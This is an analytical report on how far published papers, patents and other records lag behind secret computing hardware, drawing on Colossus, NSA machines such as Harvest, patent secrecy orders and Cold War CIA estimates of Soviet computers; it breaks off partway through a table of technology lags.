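# How far published records reveal the unpublished state of the art in AI and special-purpose computing hardware

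## What the published record is and how its lag is measured

The published record of computing hardware is everything an outsider can lawfully read about it: scientific papers, patents, product announcements, company filings, benchmark lists and official statistics. It has never covered all the hardware in use. Governments have run codebreaking machines for decades without describing them publicly, and companies have used their own chips in their data centres before announcing them. Most of these hidden machines are special-purpose hardware, which does one kind of computation much faster or more cheaply than a general computer. How far the published record lags behind them matters to anyone who has to decide how strong a cipher must be, and lately to governments that want to know how much computing power a rival has for artificial intelligence (AI).

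Secrecy about a machine can last much longer than its technical lead. Colossus, a British machine for wartime codebreaking, went into operation in December 1943, and the British government released the first photographs of it in October 1975. But *The COLOSSUS* (Randell, 1980) puts it only "nearly two years" ahead of ENIAC, the American machine that most historians had considered the first electronic computer. Someone in 1960 who wrongly believed that ENIAC came first was therefore mistaken about the state of the technology by only about two years.

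### Lead and disclosure lag

The *lead* of a hidden machine is the time from its first working use to the first openly known machine that matches it. Its *disclosure lag* is the time from that first use to its first public technical description. Colossus had a lead of about two years and a disclosure lag of more than thirty.

An invented timeline shows what happens when someone takes the disclosure lag for the lead.

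| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1990 | An agency begins to use a secret machine |
| 1993 | A university announces a machine of the same speed |
| 2015 | The agency releases a description of its machine |

The lead is three years and the disclosure lag is 25. A reader of the 2015 release who mistakes the lag for the lead may greatly overestimate what the agency has today. Suppose that the performance of open hardware doubles every two years, roughly the pace at which engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip from the 1960s to the 2010s, according to *AI Chips*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. A three-year lead is then worth a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, while a 25-year lead would be worth 2^(25/2), or about 5,800. The mistake makes the estimate about two thousand times too high, because it counts as part of the lead the 22 years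 when others had already reached the same speed but the agency had not disclosed its machine.

The disclosure lag can also be shorter than the lead. If the agency had described its machine in 1992 and nobody had matched it until 1998, the disclosure lag would be two years and the lead eight.

Both quantities are also less precise than their definitions. The disclosure lag depends on what counts as a description. IEEE Spectrum's *UK Colossus Mark I First Started Cracking Wartime Codes* gives three dates: 1975 for a picture, 1983 for an account of how the machine functioned, and 1996 for its exact use. The lag for this one machine is therefore 32, 40 or 53 years. Disclosure can also be informal. In *The First Public Discussion of the Secret Colossus Project*, Williams (2018) recalls an evening session at which one of the engineers gave far more detail than Randell's official talk had, while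 Randell reminded him of the Official Secrets Act.

A claim about a lead means little without a stated task, because the lead depends on what counts as a match. Colossus led ENIAC by two years in programmable electronic computing, but the two machines differed in size and purpose. ENIAC had about 18,000 valves and did numerical work, while the first Colossus had 1,500 and did logical operations for one family of codebreaking tasks. The lead in that codebreaking work is a different figure and probably harder to find, since few people outside the secret agencies had any reason to build a machine for it.

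### Why such machines are easy to hide, and why they are not

A central processing unit (CPU) can run any program, while an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has its function fixed when it is made. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) fall between the two. GPUs, first designed for drawing images, do many similar calculations at once, and an FPGA's owner can reconfigure its circuits after buying it. In this report, an *accelerator* is a special-purpose chip for the arithmetic of AI models. It may be a GPU, such as Nvidia's data-centre chips, or an ASIC, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Each chip is made on a *process node*, a generation of chip manufacturing named in nanometres, where a smaller number means denser circuits.

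Designing a chip for one task brings large gains. CSET estimates that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs at AI work, and that a thousandfold gain in efficiency equals 26 years of ordinary CPU improvement. An outsider who estimates secret progress by comparing a secret ASIC with a public CPU will therefore find an advantage of decades, even though the agency may have used the same process node as everyone else and only paid for a more specialized chip.

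A recent commercial chip shows the size of the effect. Taalas, a Canadian startup, hard-wired a single small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, into a chip called the HC1. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the company claims almost 17,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second for each user, more than 70 times the roughly 230 that the same model reaches on an Nvidia H200. The fastest rival among specialised suppliers reached 1,936. Twenty-four people made the chip for 30 million dollars on a 6-nanometre process. The speed seems real, since heise online measured almost 16,000 tokens per second on the company's public chatbot. However, the HC1 stores the model in a coarse number format, which somewhat reduces quality, and no outside laboratory had run benchmarks at the time of the report. AMD (2026), the American chip maker, announced in August that it had agreed to buy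 the company.

A fixed-function machine is well suited to secrecy. If it has one buyer and one task, nobody needs to publish a catalogue, train outside programmers or submit it to a public benchmark. The team can also be small, as it was at Taalas. Taalas's HC1 chip doesn't need liquid cooling or the expensive memory that other AI chips require, so fixing the function also reduces the purchases that might reveal a project.

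The HC1 can run only one model, so it is useful only while its task stays the same. Codebreaking machines have a similar limit. Moreau (2019), in *NSA FOIA*, quotes a warning from a 1988 US National Security Agency (NSA) document that users can replace a cipher in software overnight, so an attack on it may not be worth the cost. A secret fixed-function machine makes most sense against a cipher that many people will keep using for years. AI models change faster than that, which is one reason to doubt that a hidden AI project would rely on chips as specialized as the HC1.

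Manufacturing makes a chip harder to keep secret. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes the steps for a modern chip. The factory gives the designers a kit of technical data for one of its processes. The designers spend a year or longer on a cutting-edge AI chip, then return files with the complete physical layout. A mask maker uses these files to produce the stencils for each layer, the factory takes the silicon through hundreds of steps, and a different plant usually cuts, tests and packages the result. Few organisations can do all of this alone, so a secret project has to trust its suppliers, deceive them or own them. According to CSET, US, Taiwanese and South Korean companies control most of the factories able to make state-of-the-art AI chips, and US, Dutch and Japanese companies control the market for the equipment inside them.

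Large clusters are also harder to hide. Grunewald and Phenicie cite reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia chips. An organisation that wants to hide a cluster of that size has to hide the orders, the building, the staff and the electricity supply. One codebreaking chip in a basement raises none of these problems. Concealment therefore depends more on how much hardware the task requires than on whether the hardware is special-purpose.

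### Four reasons for silence

Outsiders tend to read silence as a sign of something impressive. It has at least four causes, and they carry different information.

Classification is a government's legal prohibition on disclosure, and it can apply to work done outside government laboratories. According to a Federal Register notice (2025), if the head of an interested US agency judges that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must withhold both publication of the application and the grant of a patent for as long as the national interest requires. *Invention Secrecy 2018*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), counted 5,792 of these secrecy orders in force, the most since 1993. The orders cover inventions of every kind, and outsiders cannot tell how many concern computing. The government lifts them years or decades later, but the inventions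 may remain unpublished even then. The patent office told FAS that it had no record of patents on any of the inventions it had released from secrecy that year.

Trade secrecy is a company's own choice, and it usually ends when the company starts selling the product. Buyers of a chip need its specifications, and any of them can open it up. A company that builds chips for its own use doesn't have to reveal them to buyers. Grunewald and Phenicie note that Google rented out its TPUs from its own data centres rather than selling them. Customers who rent a chip this way can measure its speed but cannot take it apart.

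Fear of export controls or sanctions also leads some companies to withhold information. Because chipmaking depends on a small number of suppliers, as CSET describes, governments can cut a chip designer off from its factory or its tools. A designer at risk may stop announcing products, or stop naming the factory that makes them, even if it would like to advertise. This silence is weak evidence of an advanced machine, because a company can have as much reason to hide a dependence on foreign equipment as to hide a breakthrough.

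A mundane cause of the lag is that engineers finish the machine first and write about it later, or never. The group that built Colossus kept paperwork to a minimum, so when the government partly relaxed its secrecy in 1975, there was still no description to publish. Randell had to work mainly from interviews with people recalling events from thirty years earlier, which many of them had tried to forget.

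The causes of lag often overlap, and the lags they produce differ greatly in length. A trade secret may last a year or two and a classified programme may stay secret for half a century, so the average of the two is not a useful estimate for either.

### The selection problem

Even a careful average of the known disclosure lags would be too low, because a hidden machine enters the sample only when somebody discloses it, and the machines with the longest lags are still missing.

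Epidemic statisticians call this right truncation. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) explains it using people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Anyone in that sample whose symptoms began on 31 March must have died within five days, because those who fell ill that day and died later are not in it. The average time from symptoms to death in the sample is therefore too short, and it is shortest for the people who fell ill last.

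The same arithmetic applies to machines. Suppose that agencies start two secret machines every year from 1977 to 2026, one hundred in all, and disclose one of each pair after ten years and the other after forty. A historian counts the disclosed machines at the end of 2026. The second column of figures uses sixty years instead of forty.

| | Slower machine stays secret 40 years | Slower machine stays secret 60 years |
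|---|---|---|
| True average lag | 25 years | 35 years |
| Machines known by the end of 2026 | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Average lag of the known machines | 16 years | 10 years |

In the second case the true average is longer, but the historian's figure is shorter because none of the machines with long lags has been made public yet. The first case also produces a false trend, in which governments seem to have become more open although nothing has changed. The historian finds an average lag of 25 years among machines begun before 1987, but a lag of ten years for every known machine begun later.

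No statistical technique can fully repair this. If F(t) is the share of all hidden machines disclosed within t years, and τ is the longest period over which anyone has been able to watch, the data determine only the ratio F(t)/F(τ), as Seaman and colleagues show for the general case. The share that stays hidden for longer than τ, 1 − F(τ), could be anywhere between zero and one. In the sixty-year case, the historian would have found exactly the same forty machines if agencies had started one machine a year and disclosed every one after ten years. An analyst can assume a smooth curve and extend it beyond the data, but Seaman and colleagues warn that a good fit inside the observed range is no evidence of a good fit outside it, especially when some cases take much longer than the rest. Disclosure delays probably vary in this way, because trade secrets are kept for a short time and classified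 programmes for a long time.

The bias is large enough to matter even where the data are good. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, cite an estimate of COVID-19's incubation period that rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after correction. They also cite a finding that the uncorrected average can underestimate the true one by up to half when cases are multiplying fast and delays are long. The history of secret computers offers only a handful of cases, compared with the thousands epidemiologists have, and its delays last decades rather than days.

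The patent secrecy orders are a milder problem than hidden machines, for which no count exists. The government publishes how many inventions it is withholding, but not what they are, a situation statisticians call censoring.

The direction in which selection distorts the known *leads* is less clear. A machine so advanced that nobody has matched it may still be secret, which would make the known leads too short. But agencies and their veterans have more reason to publicise a triumph than an expensive failure, which would make the leads too long. A commenter defending secrecy on *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, an essay about the drawbacks of secret research, conceded that the evidence cannot be "fairly sampled", which seems true for both sides of the argument.

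### Where opinions divide

Some people believe that secret agencies are decades ahead, and a figure of thirty years circulates for the NSA's lead in cryptography. That figure is suspiciously close to the delay before Colossus was disclosed, and a long-delayed disclosure would produce such a belief whatever the true lead had been. But nobody can refute the belief from the list of known cases alone, because the list leaves out anything still secret.

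Others expect a lead of a few years, or a longer one in narrow fields. Blaze (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, suspected that the NSA had a large advantage in signals-collection technology, where few civilians do research, but thought that cryptographers working in the open had become serious competitors to the agency. Schneier (2013), in *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities*, thought it reasonable to suppose that the NSA had unpublished techniques against elliptic-curve cryptography, but that longer keys would probably keep the public ahead of those techniques. The NSA document that Moreau quotes includes the sentence "Our lead is bound to diminish" and a remark that academics were finding and publishing the agency's secrets.

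One argument that a secret lead should shrink comes from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who held in 1989 that secrecy works well in a short emergency but damages an institution over time, because outsiders cannot correct its mistakes and insiders settle technical disputes by politics. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* finds this plausible but short on evidence, and objects that private companies also develop products in secret without failing in the way he predicts. One critic in the essay's comments adds that bodies such as the NSA show no obvious decline over decades of secret work. That is a fair reply to a claim of inevitable decay, but the weaker claim that secrecy does steady harm could still be true.

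Another position is that an outsider should look for physical traces, namely purchases, factories, electricity use and the chips themselves, rather than papers and patents. The case for this depends on where the advantage lies. A new mathematical attack on a cipher needs no factory that satellites could find. But a large stock of advanced chips has to come from a few companies in a few countries, so the orders leave a trace even if the owner forbids every publication. Even Colossus left one. When one of its engineers telephoned the Ministry of Supply for another couple of thousand valves, the official demanded to know what he was doing with them. The official could see from the order that the project was large, but not what the machine was for.

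## Codebreaking machines kept secret, 1943–1976

Colossus worked on a single cipher, produced by a machine from the Lorenz company. During the Second World War the German high command used this machine to encipher the orders it sent to its armies by radio teleprinter. A teleprinter represents each character as five bits, each a 0 or a 1. The Lorenz machine combined every bit with a key bit by "exclusive or", written ⊕, which gives 0 when two bits are the same and 1 when they differ. Combining a message with the same key twice restores it, so the receiver needed only an identical machine with its wheels in the same starting positions.

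### What Colossus counted

Twelve wheels produced the key. Five of them, which British codebreakers called the chi wheels, moved one step with every character. Five psi wheels moved together but irregularly, and two motor wheels determined when. Each bit Z of the enciphered message was therefore

Z = P ⊕ χ ⊕ ψ

where P is the bit of the original text and χ and ψ are the bits from the two sets of wheels. The codebreakers worked out this structure without seeing a Lorenz machine, after German operators in August 1941 sent two versions of one message with identical settings. To read a later message they had to know the pattern of pins on each wheel, which the Germans kept for some time, and then find the wheels' starting positions for that message. Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the British Post Office, led the team that built Colossus to find the positions.

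The chi wheels had 41, 31, 29, 26 and 23 positions, which makes about 22 million combinations. A machine that tested one combination per second would have needed 255 days to try them all. The mathematician Bill Tutte found a test that works on two wheels at a time, and the wheels with 41 and 31 positions have only 1,271 combinations.

Tutte looked at changes between neighbouring characters. Let ΔZ₁ stand for the first bit of a character ⊕ the first bit of the next character, so that it is 0 when the bit stays the same, and define ΔZ₂ in the same way for the second bit. The equation above then gives

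ΔZ₁ ⊕ ΔZ₂ ⊕ Δχ₁ ⊕ Δχ₂ = (ΔP₁ ⊕ ΔP₂) ⊕ (Δψ₁ ⊕ Δψ₂)

When the psi wheels stand still, the last bracket is 0. The bracket for the original text is also 0 more than half the time, because some characters tend to follow others. The left-hand side is therefore 0 at around 55 percent of the places in the message if the codebreaker has assumed the right chi positions, and at about half of them otherwise.

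That difference is small but detectable in a long message. In 5,000 characters, a wrong setting scores about 2,500, with a standard deviation of 35, while the right one scores about 2,750. Any of the 1,270 wrong settings would rarely score above 2,640.

Colossus did this counting electronically. A loop of paper tape carried the message past photocells at 5,000 characters per second, while rings of valves generated the chi bits for a new pair of positions on each lap. Counters added up the zeros, and an electric typewriter printed any score above a threshold the operator had chosen. With a 5,000-character message, each lap took one second, so all 1,271 settings took about 21 minutes. The first Colossus had 1,500 or 1,600 valves, depending on the account. The Mark 2, which first ran on 1 June 1944, had 2,400 and worked five times as fast, cutting the run to about four minutes. An earlier machine,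 Heath Robinson, had read the key from a second paper tape. At up to 2,000 characters per second, its tapes tended to stretch and break, and the operators had trouble keeping them in step.

### What a reader in 1950 would have believed

The first Colossus passed a laboratory test on 8 December 1943 and attacked its first real message on 5 February 1944. The US Army showed ENIAC to the press in mid-February 1946. Colossus therefore preceded ENIAC's public showing by 26 months counting from the test, or 24 counting from the first message, which is close to Randell's "nearly two years".

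The photographs of 1975 came almost 32 years after Colossus attacked its first message. Three of the codebreakers, Jack Good, Donald Michie and Geoffrey Timms, had written a full technical account in 1945, the *General Report on Tunny* ("Tunny" was the British name for the cipher). The British government did not release it until 2000, 56 years after that first message.

Britain's Colossus was a large electronic computing machine with more than a thousand valves, and it was working before the Americans built theirs. Someone who had read everything in print by 1950 would have believed that the Americans were the first to build such a machine. But the same reader would have had roughly the right idea of the best machine of 1950. The EDSAC computer at Cambridge, running since 1949, kept its program in memory, whereas the operators of Colossus had to set switches and plugs. The British kept two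 of their Colossi until about 1960 and took the rest apart, but publicly known machines had overtaken those two long before then.

A reader of the published record would have misjudged the safety of ciphers much more than the state of computing hardware. Nothing in print showed that a government could break a teleprinter cipher by electronic counting, so a foreign ministry choosing a cipher machine in 1950 had no published reason to fear that attack. Keeping the hardware secret had lost most of its value within a few years, but people who didn't know what the hardware was for could still be misled.

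Some knowledge of Colossus spread through the people who had worked with it. Max Newman, who had run the section that used it, went on to found the computing laboratory at Manchester where, in 1948, a computer first ran a program stored in its own memory. He knew that large valve machines could be reliable and didn't have to explain how he knew. But when Flowers asked the Bank of England for a loan to build another machine like Colossus, the bank refused because it did not believe that such a machine could work, and the Official Secrets Act prevented him from replying that he had already built several.

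### American codebreaking machines on open sale

The US Navy guarded its wartime codebreaking machines at least as closely. According to Invention & Technology's *The Code War*, even the marines who patrolled the Washington compound could not enter the building that housed the machines, and only a handful of the 4,000 people who worked there each day knew they existed. But after the war, the American codebreakers bought much of their equipment from companies that also wanted other customers, and designs began to reach the public much sooner.

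*History of NSA General-Purpose Electronic Digital Computers* (Snyder, 1964) describes how the Navy's codebreakers, who later became part of the NSA, came to order a computer called Atlas. In the summer of 1946, James Pendergrass, a young Navy mathematician, attended lectures on electronic computers at the University of Pennsylvania. He wrote a report proposing that the Navy acquire one, with example programs for problems it could solve. The codebreakers ordered Atlas from Engineering Research Associates (ERA), a company in St. Paul, Minnesota, that veterans of wartime Navy codebreaking had helped to found.

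ERA delivered Atlas on 8 December 1950. It contained about 2,700 valves and cost about $950,000. The secret project had taken its main ideas from open research. Pendergrass had based his proposal on the computer that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton was developing, and ERA borrowed much of the logical design from Whirlwind, a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Atlas also had no lead as a general-purpose computer, since EDSAC and the US National Bureau of Standards' SEAC were already running.

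ERA soon offered the public the ERA 1101, which Snyder calls almost identical to Atlas. The name was a private joke, because the Navy had ordered Atlas as Task 13, and 1101 is 13 in binary. Frank Mullaney of ERA described the 1101's design at a computer conference in December 1951, a year after the Navy had received Atlas. Atlas II, installed in October 1953, also had a commercial version, the ERA 1103.

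The company's staff also wrote a textbook, *High-Speed Computing Devices*, which appeared in 1950. It grew out of survey work for the Navy and covered the components and arithmetic of computers in detail, with the cryptography removed. A student could learn from it how to build a machine much like Atlas, but not what Atlas was for. Snyder was able to publish an account of the codebreakers' computers in a history journal in 1980. The Navy had received Atlas in 1950, so the disclosure lag was about one year for its design and thirty years for its purpose.

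### What the agencies kept for themselves

The Army's codebreakers, the other main predecessors of the NSA, built their own computer, Abner. It was complete in September 1951, but the engineers didn't finish checking its instructions until April 1952. Its programmers had tried the instruction sets of several other computers and found that none handled long streams of characters well, so they persuaded the engineers to add operations for this work, including one nicknamed "Swish".

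Abner's Swish instruction took two streams of five-bit characters from memory, compared them in groups of up to 63 characters, and stored a count of the groups that agreed. It then wrote one stream back to memory, shifted by up to eight characters, so the next comparison would use a new alignment. An ordinary computer needed many instructions for the same work. Abner was difficult to maintain, and its input and output equipment often broke down, but Snyder reports that features like Swish let it do some of the agency's jobs more efficiently than computers with faster circuits. This advantage came from its designers' knowledge of which operations codebreakers repeat most often, and an outsider could not have inferred it from the number or speed of Abner's valves.

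Secrecy could also make a project worse. In 1951 the agency chose Raytheon to build Nomad, a machine for sorting very large amounts of data. Raytheon's project manager failed to obtain full security clearance, so the agency struggled to explain to him why it wanted certain features. It cancelled the contract in 1954, after spending about $3.25 million, because of delays, rising costs and the likelihood that Nomad would be going out of date by the time it was delivered. Snyder blames both the contractor and the agency, which had awarded the contract too early and had too few technical staff to supervise it. The NSA has also called Nomad a failure and says it developed several special-purpose devices to do the work instead.

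Outsiders judging the record can seldom count failed projects such as Nomad. Without Snyder's history, which the NSA released in 2004, the 1950s would look more successful than they were. Raytheon's design for Nomad still led directly to a public machine, the Datamatic 1000, which became one of the early Honeywell computers.

The agency did better with Solo, a desk-sized copy of Atlas II that used transistors instead of valves. In 1955 it chose Philco to build the machine because no other company was then producing high-speed transistors. Solo arrived in March 1958, and Philco sold the design as the Transac S-1000, which Snyder calls the world's first commercial transistorized computer. The agency had planned forty Solos but kept only one, and its engineers spent about a year debugging it.

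Snyder's larger claims need some caution, because he was writing about his own organisation for readers inside it. He credits it with influencing IBM, Univac and Honeywell, and the contracts and delivery dates support much of this. But he gives no evidence for his statement that the agency's research on fast circuits had "undoubtedly" influenced new computers more than anything else.

Under Project Lightning, which began in 1957, the NSA paid IBM, RCA, Remington Rand and others about 25 million dollars over several years to look for circuits that might run a thousand times faster than those of the day. They investigated devices such as tunnel diodes, thin magnetic films and superconducting switches. Because this was research on components, the contractors could publish much of it as ordinary electronics. An attentive reader of engineering journals could therefore have followed the technology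 without knowing why it was being funded.

### Harvest

In 1955 IBM offered to build the NSA the first Stretch, a computer planned to be 100 to 200 times as powerful as the best existing machine, for a fixed price of $3.5 million. The NSA's technical staff thought this a great bargain, according to Snyder, but the agency declined. Its engineers doubted that the fast memory was ready, and they wanted a design closer to their own work. The agency instead paid IBM about $2 million for three studies, on memory, the design of a whole system, and magnetic tape. Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, accepted a similar offer for Stretch.

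IBM now had to satisfy three kinds of customer with one small group of designers. The nuclear laboratories wanted fast arithmetic, the NSA wanted to process very long streams of characters, and commercial buyers cared more about cost and reliability. An IBM committee settled on a common processor with separate additions for each. The NSA's addition was Harvest, whose design the agency approved in April 1958. IBM delivered the machine early in 1962, about 15 months late and 32 percent above the original cost estimate. Capek's *Harvest* counts about eight Stretch computers and one Harvest.

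Harvest was about twice as large as the Stretch computer to which IBM attached it, but it could not run on its own. It could follow ordinary instructions, like any other computer, or it could work in a mode called streaming, in which a programmer set up the hardware for one operation and then let data flow through it.

Harvest had two units, P and Q, that fetched streams of characters from memory. A logic unit combined the streams, special circuits detected chosen characters, and another unit, R, sent the result back to memory. The setup remained in place, so Harvest didn't have to fetch new instructions for every character. To count how often each letter occurred in a message, for example, an ordinary computer had to identify a letter, find its memory cell, add one and fetch the next letter. Harvest found the right cell directly by adding the letter's value to a base address, and its circuits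 repeated this step for the whole stream.

The third addition was Tractor, an automatic tape library that loaded cartridges of magnetic tape into the drives without an operator. The designers aimed for about 100 times the speed of the IBM drives then in use, and Snyder reports that Tractor met all its original goals. The fast memory missed its goal of reaching a word in 0.5 microseconds. IBM abandoned the first design in 1960, and the replacement took 0.9 microseconds.

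Few figures show what Harvest achieved in real use. According to i360Gov, an efficiency report from the 1960s described a run in which Harvest took 3 hours and 50 minutes to scan more than seven million messages, each about 500 characters long, for any of 7,000 words or phrases. That is about 250,000 characters per second. The streaming unit's peak speed of 0.3 microseconds per character would allow about 3.3 million per second, or 13 times as many. Someone who estimated the search time from that peak speed would have gotten less than 20 minutes.

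### What was public about Harvest, and when

IBM at first treated the streaming idea as confidential. Dunwell (1956), in *Harvest Report #1*, restricted his description of a "continuous stream register" to authorised IBM employees and others the company approved in writing. In May 1960, about 20 months before delivery, two of the designers, Paul Herwitz and James Pomerene, presented the machine to a public audience in a ten-page paper, "The harvest system" (dblp, *IRE-AIEE-ACM Computer Conference (Western) 1960*).

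*Planning a Computer System* (Buchholz, 1962) was published in the year that the NSA installed Harvest. It collected the Stretch team's account of the computer's design, including an 18-page chapter on Harvest called "A Nonarithmetical System Extension". The title is accurate, and a codebreaker would have learned more from it than other readers.

The disclosure lag for Harvest's design was therefore negative, but the NSA kept the machine's work secret. According to i360Gov, a black cloth covered the printer and only members of the agency could look underneath, so IBM's computer experts could not see the results. By 2008 NSA's *The extraordinary versatility and efficiency of electronic computers* openly described Harvest as a joint project with IBM and called the agency a "silent partner" of the computer industry. *HARVEST*, fpgacpu.ca's archive of documents about the machine, dates a larger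 release to 2010, when the NSA declassified papers on the machine's design and planning.

Peter Capek, a retired IBM researcher, drew on sources including declassified NSA documents, technical manuals and oral histories for a long article in IEEE Spectrum in August 2026, according to Root.cz's summary, *IBM Harvest*. The summary also describes a job code-named MORETOWN, in which Harvest searched about 11 million messages, intercepted over 16 years, for some 8,000 terms in about ten hours. The circuit design had been in a library since 1960, but facts like these, which an outsider would have needed to judge the agency's real capacity, took four or five decades to come out.

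Root.cz repeats a figure that Harvest was up to about 200 times as fast as other computers of the day on some specialised tasks. The figure probably goes back to July 1957, when 14 programmers and three engineers at the agency estimated on paper how long Harvest would need for 15 typical problems. They expected it to be faster than the equipment then in use, in most cases by a factor between two and 200. On jobs that were mainly sorting, they expected it to beat the IBM 705, a commercial computer, by a factor of 50 to 100.

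The comparison was therefore with the equipment of 1957, nearly five years before Harvest arrived, and some of that equipment was also special-purpose. If open machines doubled in performance every two years after 1957, they would have made up a factor of two by 1959 and a factor of 200 by about 1972. Harvest entered service in 1962, which gives a lead of zero to ten years, depending on the problem. The calculation is crude, because the doubling time is assumed and the estimates predate the hardware. But it suggests that "200 times faster" describes Harvest's best case and would overstate its advantage on most of the agency's work.

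Harvest's retirement date puts an upper limit on its lead over machines on open sale. The NSA retired it in February 1976 and replaced it with a Cray-1, a new supercomputer that was sold openly. Schneier (2026), in *On the NSA's Supercomputer from the 1960s*, links to Capek's article, and a reader's comment below the post quotes the article's judgement that the Cray-1 could outperform Harvest "at nearly any task, including text processing". That would make the lead 14 years at most. The true figure is probably lower, because the NSA retired Harvest after a mechanical part of Tractor wore out, not simply when a faster machine appeared. The part's manufacturer had gone out of business, and IBM did not want to rebuild the design with newer technology.

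The same reader claims that secret features of Harvest survived for years as optional extras in Cray computers, and that some reached Intel's chips. He gives no evidence. If he is right, some of the lead lasted beyond 1976 inside commercial products, where it would be very hard to detect from published specifications.

Snyder's account of why the agency wanted special-purpose hardware suggests that it probably didn't have a long lead in circuits. He writes that a special-purpose machine can outperform any general-purpose one "assuming equal states of the engineering art". The agency used the same transistors and magnetic memories as IBM's other customers, and it faced the same delays when IBM's memory research fell behind. Its advantage came from arranging those parts for a job that few others needed to do.

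### Patents under secrecy orders

Historians can date an invention's secrecy more exactly if its inventor applied for a patent, because the patent office records the dates of filing and grant. William Friedman, then the leading American army cryptologist, applied to patent a cipher machine in July 1933. The patent office granted the patent in August 2000, 67 years later and more than thirty years after his death. Laurance Safford and Donald Seiler applied to patent part of SIGABA, another American cipher machine, in December 1944, and the office granted that patent in January 2001.

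These delays are almost no guide to how advanced the machines were when the secrecy ended. Both dated from the era of electromechanical rotors, which electronic ciphers had replaced decades earlier. Friedman's application may have stayed secret partly because nobody had a pressing reason to review it, although publishing it could also have helped a country that still used rotor machines.

Most wartime secrecy orders ended much sooner. The economist Daniel Gross found in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019) that the US patent office issued about 11,200 of them, especially in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and that the government lifted nearly all of them together when the war ended. The typical delay was therefore a few years. Friedman's 67 years are an extreme case, and an outsider who took them as normal would overestimate the delay by a factor of ten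 or more.

Gross also found that companies that received the orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960. The orders held back commercial use and follow-on inventions by others. As far as he could tell, they did keep sensitive technology out of public view. His results give some support to the argument that secrecy slows progress, but they concern private companies whose work the government had restricted. They don't show whether an agency also slows down when it keeps its own machines secret and has the money to continue.

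Colossus would not have appeared in a count of patent secrecy orders, because a government that builds a machine for itself does not need to apply for a patent.

### Noticing that papers have stopped

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. In 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly concluded that the United States had made the subject secret because it was working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

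The inference was strong because physicists had been publishing so much on fission, with nearly a hundred papers in 1939, the year the discovery became public. Flyorov also knew who the main researchers were, so he could see that they had all stopped publishing on it. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to withhold such papers, at first voluntarily.

But the physicists might have stopped publishing because the war had moved them to radar and other urgent work. To use invented numbers, if so complete a silence had a 90 percent chance with a bomb project and a 30 percent chance without one, observing it would triple the odds of a project. Someone who had thought the chance was one in four would now think it was one in two, which is a large change but well short of proof. The Soviet leadership did not have to rely on this argument, because its spies had already obtained British reports on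 the feasibility of a bomb. Historians therefore disagree about how much Flyorov's letter mattered.

Flyorov could not tell from the missing papers how far the Americans had got. In April 1942 they had not yet run a nuclear reactor, and would not until that December. The missing papers were evidence of an effort, but he would have seen the same gap in the journals if the project had been failing.

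Looking for gaps in the published literature would have revealed little about the codebreaking machines. Nobody had published research on electronic codebreaking before the war, so a reader in 1943 could not have noticed that papers had stopped appearing. By 1960 the ordinary literature covered the circuits, the computers and even Harvest's streaming design, so a search would have found few gaps.

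## How the West estimated Soviet computers, 1959–1991

Western governments spent much of the Cold War estimating how far Soviet computers lagged behind American ones, partly to decide which machines their own companies could sell to the Soviet Union. Since 1991, Russian engineers and historians have published accounts of computers that Soviet institutes built in secret for missile defence and early-warning radars, so researchers can now check some of the estimates. But the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) removed passages from its reports before releasing them, so it may have known about machines that the released text doesn't mention.

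### What the analysts had to go on

Soviet engineers wrote openly about their civilian computers, but Western readers had trouble using the articles. RAND, an American research institute that translated some of them, warned that articles on the same machine often contradicted each other and that relying on any single one could be "treacherous". Even fairly recent articles described machines designed several years earlier. Published speeds also tended to be too high. In *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), CIA analysts rejected the 800,000 operations per second that Soviet publications often gave for the SM-4 minicomputer in favor of 215,000, which also came from Soviet publications.

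Trade fairs and export brochures filled some gaps. In 1983 the Leipzig fair displayed a Nairi-41 minicomputer that wasn't running, and the Budapest fair displayed a scale model of the ES-1036 mainframe. Emigrants often told the analysts that the Elbrus, a large computer with several processors, was meant for missile defence. An American company received a Soviet K587 microprocessor in 1978, and those who examined it concluded that Soviet engineers could design their own chips and not only copy foreign ones. Access to large machines was rarer. The CIA's analysts noted beneath a detailed table of mainframe specifications that they had not confirmed any of the figures on an actual computer.

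Soviet purchases abroad were better evidence about manufacturing. In December 1976, a Japanese company handed over a factory it had built in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on fine wires. The factory could in theory produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of its capacity for that period. In its report, the CIA attributed the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals, not to the equipment.

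### The lag in years

The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that Soviet factories had made about 800 computers in 1970, compared with 16,000 made in the United States. It judged Soviet designs at least a generation behind, because every Soviet computer in production used separate transistors while most new American ones used integrated circuits. It recognised only one large-scale Soviet model, the BESM-6, and counted 32 of these machines by the end of 1970. It also took Moscow's repeated attempts to buy whole integrated-circuit factories as a sign that Soviet industry could not yet make enough of these circuits.

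The 1985 report gave the lag for each technology separately. Its analysts paired a Soviet product with the American product it most resembled and subtracted the American delivery date from the Soviet one. The pairing was often easy because Soviet engineers had copied so much. The SM-4, for example, was a copy of the American PDP-11/34A minicomputer and went into production about four years after it.

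| Technology | American lead, as estimated in 1985 |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
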